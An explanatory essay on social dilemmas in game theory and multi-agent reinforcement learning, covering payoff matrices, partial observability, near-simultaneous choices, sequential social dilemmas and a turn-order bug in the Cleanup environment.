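# Partial observability and near-simultaneous decisions in multi-agent social dilemmas

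## What does a payoff matrix leave out of a social dilemma?

In a social dilemma, all the parties do better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect. Overfishing, pollution and arms races are common examples. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on the choices of others, usually represents such a dilemma as a small table called a payoff matrix. Each of two players chooses once, either "cooperate" or "defect", before seeing the other's choice.

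Real choices seldom fit a payoff matrix. They take time, so one party can often see the other begin to choose and respond before the choice is complete. Choices that overlap in this way are called near-simultaneous decisions. Much of the situation, and much of what the other party has done, may also be hidden, which is called partial observability.

A payoff matrix lists each player's options and what each combination of choices earns them, but it leaves out what the players can observe of each other's behaviour. Suppose two fishers work the same bay from harbours on opposite shores. Each can stop at an agreed limit, which lets the stock recover, or keep fishing until the nets are full. Each can see the other's boat set out, and an early start with extra nets suggests a plan to overfish, but neither can see how much the other brings ashore.

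### Four payoffs and three games

Four letters stand for what a player can earn. R, the reward, is the payoff to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, is the payoff to each when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a matrix game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

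1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

The third condition is the least obvious. If R is 3, S is 0 and T is 7, two fishers who take turns overfishing average 3.5 each. That is more than the 3 they would each get if both always held back, so mutual restraint is no longer their best option.

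The fourth condition contains the two motives for defection, greed and fear. Greed is present when T exceeds R, because a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Fear is present when P exceeds S, because a player who expects defection loses less by defecting too. Both words refer to differences between payoffs, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states explicitly that they imply nothing about thoughts or feelings. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still uses the same four conditions, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the test to players with unequal payoffs by requiring that greed or fear hold for both players.

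Three games serve as the standard examples. The numbers are those of Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear both push players towards defection. In the Stag Hunt, only fear does. The game is named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. No hunter wants to desert a partner who is sure to stay, but a hunter who stays alone goes hungry. In Chicken, only greed pushes players towards defection. Each player would like to exploit a partner who gives way, but mutual defection is the worst result for both, as when two drivers race towards each other and neither swerves.

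*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of the psychological literature, uses a narrower definition, in which defecting must give a player a higher payoff whatever the others do. In one of Dawes's examples, a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, each resident is better off driving because one car adds almost nothing to the smog, but everyone would be better off if everyone cycled. This definition includes the Prisoner's Dilemma but excludes the Stag Hunt and Chicken. The wider definition is more useful here because the three games differ in how much a player should care about what the other will do.

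### When it matters what the other will do

A strategy is dominant when it does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it earns 4 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. The Stag Hunt and Chicken have no dominant strategy, so theorists use the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) lists the equilibria in which neither player randomises. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Chicken also has two, in each of which one player cooperates and the other defects.

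Simple arithmetic shows the value of forecasting the partner's choice. Let q be the probability a player assigns to the partner cooperating.

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 3q. Defection is ahead by exactly 1, whatever q is.
- In the Stag Hunt cooperating earns 4q and defecting earns 1 + 2q. Cooperation is ahead when q is more than one half.
- In Chicken cooperating earns 1 + 2q and defecting earns 4q. Cooperation is ahead when q is less than one half.

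A player who faces a Prisoner's Dilemma once, and whose choice cannot affect the partner's, gains nothing by predicting what the partner will do. In a Stag Hunt the player should match the partner's likely choice, and in Chicken do the opposite. Fishers who glimpse another boat's preparations could therefore find the information useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma, reassuring in a Stag Hunt, or an opportunity to exploit the other boat in Chicken.

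### Who knows what, and when

Game theorists call two moves simultaneous if neither player knows the other's move when making its own, even if the moves happen at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. Their game is simultaneous if neither knows what the other has decided, even if one commits months before the other. Chess is sequential because each player sees the last move before answering it. If one fisher sails at four in the morning and another at five, their moves are still simultaneous if fog hides the first boat from the second fisher.

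A player who must choose without seeing the other's move has two plans, cooperate or defect, while one who sees it first has four: cooperate regardless, defect regardless, copy the move, or do the opposite. Theorists draw such a game as a tree, with a branch for each move and a record of what each player knows at each fork. A two-by-two matrix omits the order of play and what each player knows, so several different trees can share one matrix. According to the encyclopedia, conclusions drawn from the matrix alone are unreliable when the order of play affects the result.

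Once one player can respond to another, it also matters whether a promised response is credible. Suppose that the fishers are in a game of Chicken, that Ann chooses first, and that Ben, who will see her choice, has announced that he will overfish whatever she does. If Ann believes him, her best choice is restraint, which gets her 1 instead of 0, and Ben then gets 4. Neither gains by changing plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But Ben's threat is not credible, because if Ann did overfish, he would get 1 by giving way and 0 by carrying out the threat. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which rules out Ben's plan because it requires each player's plan to be a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Plans that meet this standard can be found by backward induction, which means reasoning from the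 last move back to the first. In this game, the result is that Ann overfishes and Ben gives way.

A repeated game adds time by having the same players play the same matrix round after round, learning after each round what the other did. The idea is as old as the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. If both players know which round is the last, backward induction implies that they will never cooperate. They will defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it cannot earn later cooperation, and so on back to the first round. This argument requires very strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other's rationality, and people in long games of fixed length mostly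 do not play as it predicts, except near the end.

With no known last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium even among purely selfish players. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's experiment, described a plan now called GRIM: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect forever. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Against a partner who plays GRIM, steady cooperation earns R/(1 − δ) in total, while defecting at once earns T in the first round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ). With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one third or more, a condition the fishers would easily meet. But the calculation assumes that a defection is discovered in the round in which it happens, and within each round the players still choose without knowing each other's current move.

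### Five omissions

Leibo and colleagues, then researchers at the AI company DeepMind, name five features of real social dilemmas that the matrix ignores.

1. They extend over time. A fishing season is a long run of small decisions.
2. "Cooperate" and "defect" describe policies, meaning rules that map what a player has observed to its next action. Casting a net is neither cooperative nor selfish in itself; a habit of casting after reaching the limit is selfish.
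3. Cooperativeness can come in degrees. A fisher can exceed the limit by a basket or by a boatload.
4. The decisions happen only "quasi-simultaneously", because each player can pick up something of what the other is starting to do and take it into account.
5. The players have only partial information about the state of the world and about one another's activities.

To include these features, the researchers proposed the sequential social dilemma, a model in which players follow whole policies instead of making single choices. They then had simple learning programs play two simulated games, gathering apples and hunting in a pack. Both games could produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so they looked identical in matrix form. Yet larger neural networks made the programs defect more often in the apple game and less often in the hunt. Leibo and colleagues explain that attacking a rival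 is harder to learn than picking apples in peace, whereas hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

This is good evidence that the matrix leaves out something that affects behaviour, but the evidence is about policies and how hard they are to learn. The experiments varied the supply of apples, the rewards for hunting together and the make-up of the learners, but kept the size of each player's field of view fixed. They left open how much quasi-simultaneous choice matters on its own, and how much partial information does.

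There is reason to expect that the details a payoff matrix leaves out matter a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a lakeside householder decides whether to fertilise her garden every month, not just once, and can first see what her neighbours did and how the lake responded. The entry suggests that this kind of realism may make cooperation possible. But a real householder might see less than the one in the example. She might notice a neighbour carrying a sack of fertiliser across the lawn and never learn how much of it ended up in the water.

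### Leaked choices and hidden facts

Quasi-simultaneous choice and partial information are easy to confuse because both concern what the players know. Game theory's terminology adds to the confusion. In the textbook sense, a game has imperfect information if any player ever has to move without knowing everything that has happened so far. Every simultaneous game meets that definition, including the plain matrix game. But the only thing players don't know in a matrix game is the other player's current choice. They know the options and the payoffs, and in the standard repeated version they also know every past move.

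Relative to that starting point, near-simultaneous decisions add to what a player knows, while partial observability takes away from it. A fisher who sees the other boat leave early with extra nets learns, through this information leak, something that players in the matrix game would not know. In the standard repeated game, a fisher would know what the other landed last week, but under partial observability the fisher may be unable to tell.

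Near-simultaneous decisions and partial observability also affect different parts of the problem. When decisions are nearly simultaneous, a player can respond to the other's choice while it is still under way, which allows strategies such as copying. Partial observability makes it harder to link an action to its later consequences. If a fisher's nets come up half empty in May, the neighbour may have overfished in April, or the water may just have been cold. A fisher who follows GRIM, which never cooperates again after a perceived defection, could end years of cooperation even if cold water was the cause.

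A voting example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much depends on what players know about each other's present choices. Twenty-five people support a proposal that needs thirteen votes, and voting is a small nuisance. A supporter who knows that exactly twelve others are voting should vote, because that vote decides the matter. If any other number are voting, the supporter should stay at home. A supporter who has almost no idea how many others will vote can expect to do better by staying at home in every case, and if all of them reason like that, the proposal fails. The payoffs are the same in both cases. The entry also points out that the well-informed case is odd because, if its conditions held strictly, the others would know each supporter's choice at the very time it was made. It suggests treating this case as the limit of games in which the players have almost full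 information. The oddity disappears when choices take time to carry out, because a player can learn about another's unfinished choice from the part already done, as when a fishing boat has left the harbour but has not yet cast its nets.

In practice, a single obstacle can affect both kinds of knowledge. Fog over the bay hides both the catch and the boat, so players lose information about what has already happened and about what others are doing now. An experiment that only widens the players' view changes both kinds of knowledge at once, and if cooperation then rises or falls, you can't tell from the result alone which change was responsible.

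## How is a dilemma modelled when choices unfold over time and are only partly seen?

To separate the effect of an early glimpse from that of a hidden fact, a model has to specify what each player can observe at every moment. Theorists do this with the partially observable Markov game, in which play proceeds in short time steps, the players' actions change the situation, and each player has its own limited view of it. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the players' present actions. Some authors call this a "partially observable stochastic game"; *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) treats the two names as synonyms.

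### The parts of the model

Leibo and colleagues build the two-player version from five parts. For Ann and Ben, the two fishers, these would be:

- a set of states, each a complete description of one instant, such as where both boats are, what each has aboard and how many fish remain in the bay;
- a set of actions for each player, such as steering, casting a net or waiting;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
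- a reward function for each player, which gives what that player earns in the current step;
- an observation function, which gives each player's view of the current state. Ann's view might include Ben's boat when it is within a mile of hers, but never the inside of his hold.

A policy takes a player's observation and returns a probability for each action. Its long-term payoff is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward in the first step, r₁ the reward in the second, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues mostly used 0.99, which makes a reward 100 steps away count about 37% as much as an immediate one. A matrix game is the special case with a single state, which both players observe fully.

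In this version an observation depends only on the current state, so Ann learns of Ben's actions only through their effects on the state, such as his boat's new position. More general versions, like the one in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), let observations depend directly on the players' latest actions, and let a policy use everything a player has seen and done so far. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) also separates public observations, which all players know that all players have, from private ones. A flare over the bay is a public observation. If Ann sees Ben's nets through a telescope, her observation is private, and Ben has to guess whether she has seen them.

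Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, use one function to model two kinds of partial view. A view can be noisy, so that Ann sometimes mistakes ordinary nets for large ones, or it can merge several states, so that a full hold and an empty hold look the same from outside. In either case, what a player can infer from an observation depends on how the other player behaves. Suppose Ann's nets come up half empty in 80% of the seasons after Ben has overfished and in 20% of the others. If Ben overfishes in one season out of ten and Ann's nets come up half empty, the probability that he has just overfished is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If he overfishes in half of all seasons, the probability is 80%.

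Memory can make up for limited observation. In one of Barfuss and Mann's experiments, a single learner earned 1 whenever it moved between two places and lost 1 whenever it stayed put, but it could not observe where it was. Without memory, it could do no better than choose at random, which earned zero on average. Once it could remember its own last action, it learned to alternate its actions and earned the maximum. Memory also matters in a dilemma, because a player without it cannot follow GRIM, the strategy of defecting forever after one defection, unless the defection has a lasting effect on what the player observes.

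### Simultaneous steps, overlapping choices

Within each time step, the players still choose their actions simultaneously, though a simulator has to process them in some order, which can matter when both players want the same square. Information leaks because cooperating or defecting takes many steps. Ben's action in the first step changes the state, and Ann observes the new state in the second and can respond to a plan that Ben has barely begun. If overfishing takes 200 steps, from loading the nets to hauling in the last one, she may have 199 opportunities to respond.

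Near-simultaneity and partial observability enter the model in different places. The number of steps that a choice takes determines how often a player could respond to it, and the observation function determines what the player can observe when responding. A modeller can change either while holding the other fixed. The modeller also chooses the length of a step, which matters because no player can react in less than one step. Treating a whole fishing trip as one step reduces the model to the matrix game.

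### From policies back to payoffs

To test whether such a game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues sort its policies into two sets. The researcher picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, and those above the upper threshold count as defecting. Policies in between belong to neither set, because cooperativeness comes in degrees.

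One policy from the cooperative set and one from the defecting set are enough to calculate the four long-term payoffs in the empirical payoff matrix. Each player gets R when both follow the cooperative policy and P when both follow the defecting one. When the policies differ, the cooperative player gets S and the defecting player gets T. A Markov game, together with its two sets of policies, is a sequential social dilemma if this matrix meets the conditions for a social dilemma for at least one starting state.

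The matrix is "empirical" because researchers usually estimate it by making trained policies play each other. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) does this for a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two players who reached the stag together got 25 each, a player who reached a plant got 2, and one who met the stag alone lost 1. The researchers trained hunters by making the plants worthless for the first half of training, and foragers by ordinary training. They then averaged the payoffs over 5,000 episodes for each pairing. In one variant, two hunters earned about 15.3 each and two foragers about 2 each. In mixed pairs, the forager also earned about 2, while the hunter earned less than 0.5. These payoffs form a Stag Hunt, as intended, but R, the payoff to each of two hunters, is well short of 25. The entries in an empirical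 payoff matrix depend on how skilfully the policies play as well as on the rewards set by the rules.

### A dilemma in two steps

The smallest game with an information leak has two steps and can be solved by hand. Let R = 3, S = 0, T = 3.5 and P = 1, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed (T − R) is 0.5 and fear (P − S) is 1. In the first step, Ann and Ben each visibly prepare for C, by loading ordinary nets, or for D, by loading extra ones. In the second step, each sees what the other has prepared for and either continues or switches. Switching means returning to harbour to change nets, which reduces that player's payoff by k = 0.75. Payoffs otherwise depend only on the final choices.

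Backward induction starts with the second step, which the players can reach in three ways.

1. Both have headed for C. If Ben continues, Ann gets 3 by continuing and 3.5 − 0.75 = 2.75 by switching. Late defection does not pay, so both can continue and earn 3.
2. Ann has headed for C and Ben for D. Ben does better to continue whatever Ann does, since he gets 3.5 rather than 2.25 if she cooperates and 1 rather than −0.75 if she defects. Ann therefore expects him to defect. She gets 0 by continuing and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 by switching, so she retaliates. Ann ends with 0.25 and Ben with 1.
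3. Both have headed for D. For the reasons that kept Ben on course in the previous case, both continue and earn 1.

With these results filled in, the first step becomes a matrix game of its own. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben heads for C | Ben heads for D |
|---|---|---|
| Ann heads for C | 3, 3 | 0.25, 1 |
| Ann heads for D | 1, 0.25 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs R, S, T and P are now 3, 0.25, 1 and 1, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Greed is no longer a reason to defect, since an early defector earns 1 instead of 3, but fear still is, since heading for C alone earns 0.75 less than defecting. Ann should head for C if she thinks the chance that Ben will do so is more than 3/11, or about 27%. Visibility has made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still one too: if Ben is going to head for D, Ann gets 1 by doing the same and 0.25 otherwise. Even after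 both have headed for C, they need some trust, since each would switch if it expected the other to switch.

The result depends on the switching cost k. If k were below 0.5, each player would gain by defecting at the last moment, when the other could no longer respond. If k were above 1, Ann would lose more by switching than by letting Ben exploit her, so Ben could defect without her retaliating. Cooperation needs k to be above T − R (greed) and below P − S (fear), which is possible only if fear exceeds greed. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, greed and fear both equal 1, so no switching cost would sustain cooperation.

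Lipman and Wang (2000), in *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games*, proved that a similar condition applies to a much longer game. Their players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma over a fixed stretch of time, earn payoffs throughout, and incur a small cost whenever they change action. If P − S exceeds T − R and the periods are short enough relative to the switching cost, the players can cooperate in every period in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where every threat is credible. With time t left, cheating gains about (T − R)t and punishing a cheat saves about (P − S)t. So whenever cheating would gain more than the switching cost, punishing would also save more than that cost. If T − R is larger than P − S, then at some date cheating still gains more than the switching cost but punishing saves less, and cooperation unravels from that date back to the start. Mutual defection is an equilibrium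 in both cases.

*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, by Caruana and Einav, describes a game still closer to the two-step game. Players announce what they intend to do by a deadline, may change their minds as often as they like at a cost that rises over time, and earn payoffs only from their final actions. Because they move in turn, the game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium except in cases of exact ties. In one example, a firm considers entering a market whose incumbent could fight it off. If each firm chose only once, in either order, either the incumbent would fight and keep the newcomer out, or the newcomer would enter peacefully. When the firms can see each other's plans and revise their own, the newcomer stays out and the incumbent never fights, an outcome that neither order of single moves would produce. Early on, the incumbent could afford to respond to an entry plan by preparing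 to fight. By the time that response becomes too expensive, it is also too expensive for the newcomer to start entering.

### When the heading may go unseen

Fog can be added to the two-step game. Let q now stand for the probability that a player sees the other's heading before the second step, and suppose that a player who sees nothing continues as planned. If Ann has headed for C and Ben heads for D, she notices with probability q and retaliates, which leaves him with 1. Otherwise she continues, and he gets 3.5. His average is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.5, or 3.5 − 2.5q. He would have earned 3 by cooperating, so early defection does not pay when

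3 ≥ 3.5 − 2.5q, that is, q ≥ 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

In general, the condition is q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The switching cost does not appear in it and only has to lie in the range that rules out late defection and makes retaliation worthwhile. Ann's plan is also reasonable, because if both players are expected to head for C, seeing nothing gives her no reason for alarm.

In the repeated game, cooperation under GRIM is stable if the chance of another round is at least the same fraction, (T − R)/(T − P). So a chance of being seen in time can deter defection as well as an equal chance of meeting again. The next table gives the first-step payoffs at different levels of visibility, with R = 3 and P = 1 throughout.

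| q | T | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.975 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | Borderline |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.125 | −0.75 | 0.875 | Stag Hunt |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −2 | 0.75 | Stag Hunt |

Better visibility reduces greed more than fear. Fear falls only from 1 to 0.75 even when the players see everything, because a cooperator who spots a defector in time still loses some payoff by changing course. The calculation assumes that players never mistake a move towards C for a move towards D. If they did, Ann would sometimes retaliate against a partner who was cooperating.

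The two-step game also exposes a weakness in the definition of a sequential social dilemma, because the type of dilemma depends on which policies the researcher chooses. If the cooperative policy is "head for C and never switch" and the defecting one is "head for D and never switch", the empirical payoff matrix is 3, 0, 3.5, 1, a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if both players see everything. If the cooperative policy is instead "head for C, but switch on seeing D", with the same rules and visibility, the matrix is 3, 0.25, 1, 1, a Stag Hunt.

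*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines a social dilemma without labelling policies as cooperative. It counts a Markov game as a social dilemma if the price of anarchy, the ratio of the players' best possible total payoff to their total in the worst equilibrium, exceeds 1. In the two-step game with full visibility, the best total is 6 and the worst equilibrium yields 2, so the ratio is 3. The drawback is that this definition requires finding the equilibria, which, as Yasir and colleagues note, is often intractable in games of this kind.

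### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues applied their definition to two games on a grid, Gathering and Wolfpack. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. At each step, a player could move in four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. Each player saw only 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, so its view changed as it moved and turned. The players were deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn by trial and error to estimate the long-term value of each action. Each network learned independently and treated the other player as part of its surroundings.

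In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and a picked apple grows back after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, but removing it leaves the attacker alone with the apples. The researchers therefore measured defection by how often a player fired while both were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more where apples grew back slowly or removal lasted longer. They rarely fired when apples were plentiful and removals were short.

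In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance is rewarded, and each gets more if both are within it. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for joint captures or the capture distance was larger. Sometimes they met first and then hunted as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until the other arrived. The waiting wolf has begun to cooperate, but it depends on its partner arriving before the prey gets away.

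To build the empirical payoff matrices, the researchers took cooperators from settings that had produced peaceful or joint behaviour and defectors from settings that had produced aggressive or solitary behaviour, and paired them off. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple, and fear from the danger of being removed. Two aggressive players each did better than a peaceful player facing an aggressive one, because they tended to take turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack yielded all three standard games, depending on the settings.

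Larger networks raised defection in Gathering but lowered it in Wolfpack. The other two changes to the learners each had the same effect in both games. Players that put more weight on future rewards defected more. In Gathering, this was probably because an attack brings rewards only after the rival has gone. Players that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. The researchers suggest that the extra experience helped players evade attacks more than it helped them attack in Gathering, and that it helped them coordinate in Wolfpack.

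That last result may reflect an effect of near-simultaneous choice. An attacker has to line up its beam and hit twice, which may give an alert target time to step aside and so make attacking less worthwhile. But the researchers did not measure dodging separately or vary how easily a target could see an attack coming.

### What the experiments left untested

Players in Gathering and Wolfpack have only partial information and make decisions almost simultaneously. The researchers kept the observation window fixed across experiments and never changed how quickly one player could respond to another.

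The policies also had no memory and mapped only the current view to an action, so a player could respond to a rival in front of it but could not remember what a rival had done once it left the window. This rules out most of the strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games. A memoryless player can still retaliate in the two-step game if it can see the other player's heading when it makes its second choice.

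The empirical payoff matrix is also limited because it treats each policy as a single choice made at the start. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2023), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, identify this as a general feature of matrices estimated from simulations. In their running example, one player picks one of ten actions. An event then has outcome A or B, with probabilities that depend on the action, and the second player sees the outcome but not the action. A matrix records the average payoff for each pair of strategies but omits that the second player responds to A or B. The averages are not biased, but they cannot show whether a strategy did badly because the player saw nothing or because it saw the outcome and had no good response.

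They instead estimate a game tree that keeps some of the order of events and of what each player knows. With the same amount of simulation, the tree gave much more accurate payoff estimates than the matrix, even when it kept only a little of this structure. A follow-up, *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025), uses such trees to look for stricter kinds of equilibrium, a family that includes subgame perfection. This helps in a dilemma with leaks, because whether Ann's retaliation is credible depends on the order of moves.

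A matrix also leaves out factors unrelated to information. In Yasir and colleagues' grid Stag Hunt, both players saw the whole board, and eight variants had the same rewards but differed in where the players and the stag started and how the stag moved. Pairs learned to hunt together much of the time in five variants but almost always gathered plants in the other three, in all of which the stag moved at random. Players first trained to hunt kept hunting in those three variants too, so cooperation was feasible there but hard to discover. The researchers estimated matrices only for those three, so the comparison with the other five relies on all eight having the same rewards. An experiment on visibility has to guard against this kind of effect, since a wider view might simply make hunting easier to learn.

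### More than two players

A payoff matrix for five fishers needs five dimensions, one for each fisher. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* instead uses a Schelling diagram, which has one line for a player's payoff from cooperating and another for the payoff from defecting, both plotted against the number of other players who cooperate.

Suppose each fisher who holds back gives up 1 now but adds 0.5 to what each of the five fishers, including that one, earns later. If n others hold back, a fisher gets 0.5(n + 1) − 1 by joining them and 0.5n by overfishing. Overfishing, or defection, therefore earns a fisher 0.5 more however many others hold back, although each earns 1.5 if everyone holds back and nothing if nobody does.

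The game is a sequential social dilemma if universal cooperation gives players a higher payoff than either universal defection or being exploited by defectors, and if fear or greed is present. Fear means that the defection line is above the cooperation line at the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate, and greed means that it is above at the right, where most do. The printed formulas are imprecise in one place, because they use the average payoff of cooperators in a group that has none, so the conditions are easier to read off the diagram. The conditions also omit a counterpart to the matrix condition 2R > T + S, so they allow games in which players would do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

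The study's dilemmas were two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a separate aquifer. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are still hanging nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. Both are intertemporal dilemmas, in which defection is the best policy over any short enough horizon and the harm it does comes later. To draw the diagrams, the researchers forced some players to cooperate or defect by changing what they could do, such as by removing their ability to clean. The diagrams include only how many players cooperate, so they leave out who can see whom. For example, a player in the orchard may be unable to see who is cleaning.

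*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) also considers the smallest coalition whose members gain by cooperating. In the fishing example it is three, since two fishers who hold back alone only break even. A larger minimum generally requires more coordination. The review notes that the standard definition covers only symmetrical games, whereas real players differ in their rewards, abilities and senses. Two fishers whose catches pay the same still face different dilemmas if one can see the bay from harbour and a headland blocks the other's view.

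Researchers still use the many-player definition in much the same form. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for nine games in which every player sees an area of 11 by 11 squares. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applies it to language-model agents in games whose hidden rules change between episodes. A fixed viewing area is sensible for comparing learning methods, but it leaves the effect of visibility unmeasured. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) varies visibility, giving players the full state in its main experiments and a restricted view in another.

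## Who acts first when the model says everyone acts at once?

In the Markov games that Leibo and colleagues use, all players act simultaneously in each time step. But a program that runs such a game usually collects the actions and then carries them out one at a time, in some internal order. If two players head for the same square, the program may give it to whichever comes first in its list, even if nobody meant one player to move first.

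### How a tie-break can change the dilemma

Suppose a shoal in Ann and Ben's bay has room for only one boat. If both leave the fish to spawn, each earns 3. If only one fishes the shoal, that player earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both head for it in the same step, their payoffs depend on how the program resolves the conflict.

| Rule when both head for the shoal | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Resulting game |
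|---|---|---|
| Neither gets in | 0, 0 | Chicken |
| A coin toss decides who gets in | 2, 2 on average | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Ann always gets in | 4, 0 | Ann should always go, so Ben should stay away |

Under all three rules, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. The rules differ only in what the players earn when both defect, and this difference changes the type of dilemma.

### Agent Environment Cycle games

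*Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model that makes explicit the order in which agents act. On each turn, one agent receives an observation and acts. A "next-agent function" then gives the probability that each agent will act next, which can depend on the current state, who has just acted and what they did. The order can therefore be fixed, random or dependent on play, as in Uno, where some cards skip a player or reverse the direction.

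The environment counts as an extra agent, number 0. A player's action changes the state deterministically, and any randomness comes from the environment's turns. Rewards can follow any turn, which makes it easier to trace them to the action that produced them. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) describes a library of 63 games that uses this model.

A model in which players take turns might seem unable to represent simultaneous choices. But Terry and colleagues prove that every partially observable Markov game has an equivalent Agent Environment Cycle game, and the reverse. Two games are equivalent here if they produce the same states and observations with the same probabilities, and the same rewards. For Ann and Ben, one step of the original game becomes three turns:

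1. Ann observes the bay and chooses an action. The program stores her action but leaves the bay unchanged.
2. Ben observes the bay and chooses an action, which the program also stores. His observation does not include Ann's stored action.
3. The environment applies both stored actions together, using the original game's transition function, and gives out the rewards.

With N players, this takes N + 1 turns, one for each player and one for the environment. Each state of the new game is a list (s, a₁, …, a_N), where s is a state of the original game and the other entries are the stored actions. A player's turn changes only that player's own entry, and observations depend only on s. If s has the same probabilities in both games at the start of a step, it also does at the end, because the environment's turn uses the original transition function. Both games start in the same state, so by induction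 they match after every step. Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which the players lay their cards face down one after another, then turn them all over together.

A model in which everyone acts at once can represent a turn-based game if the state records whose turn it is. Every player submits an action at every step, but the transition function uses only the action of the player whose turn it is. In chess, for example, the waiting player would submit a dummy move. If the rewards are random, the state also has to record which rewards came up.

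The proof depends on keeping the stored actions hidden. If Ben could see Ann's stored action on his turn, he would be playing a sequential game, even though the available actions and payoffs would stay the same.

### The Cleanup bug

Terry and colleagues found that processing order has an unintended effect in a popular open-source version of Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from the water. A player cleans by firing three parallel beams, each up to five tiles long. Each beam cleans the first dirty tile it meets and stops there. The program fires one player's beams at a time, always in the order of the players' internal numbers.

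In Terry and colleagues' example, two dirty tiles lie one behind the other in front of a player, Ben. A second player, Ann, can reach only the nearer tile. If Ann has the lower number, she acts first and cleans the nearer tile, so Ben's beam passes over it and cleans the farther one. If Ben has the lower number, his beam stops at the nearer tile and cleans it, which leaves Ann nothing to clean, and the farther tile stays dirty.

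If only one player cleaned, they would clean one tile. A second cleaner therefore adds a tile only if Ann has the lower number. Cleaning is the cooperative act in this game, so the arbitrary numbering of players changes how much cooperation is worth to the group.

The program chose at random when two players wanted the same square, but its developers had overlooked the beams, and the bug went unnoticed for years. Terry and colleagues did not measure how much it affected what players learned, but they did test a related problem in another game, Pursuit, where eight pursuers try to surround 30 randomly moving evaders. The evaders moved after the pursuers but before the program checked for captures, so a surrounded evader could still slip away. Swapping two lines of code removed this randomness from the reward. Over four training runs, average rewards rose by 22% with one learning method and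 16% with another. Some of that gain may reflect easier captures rather than better learning.

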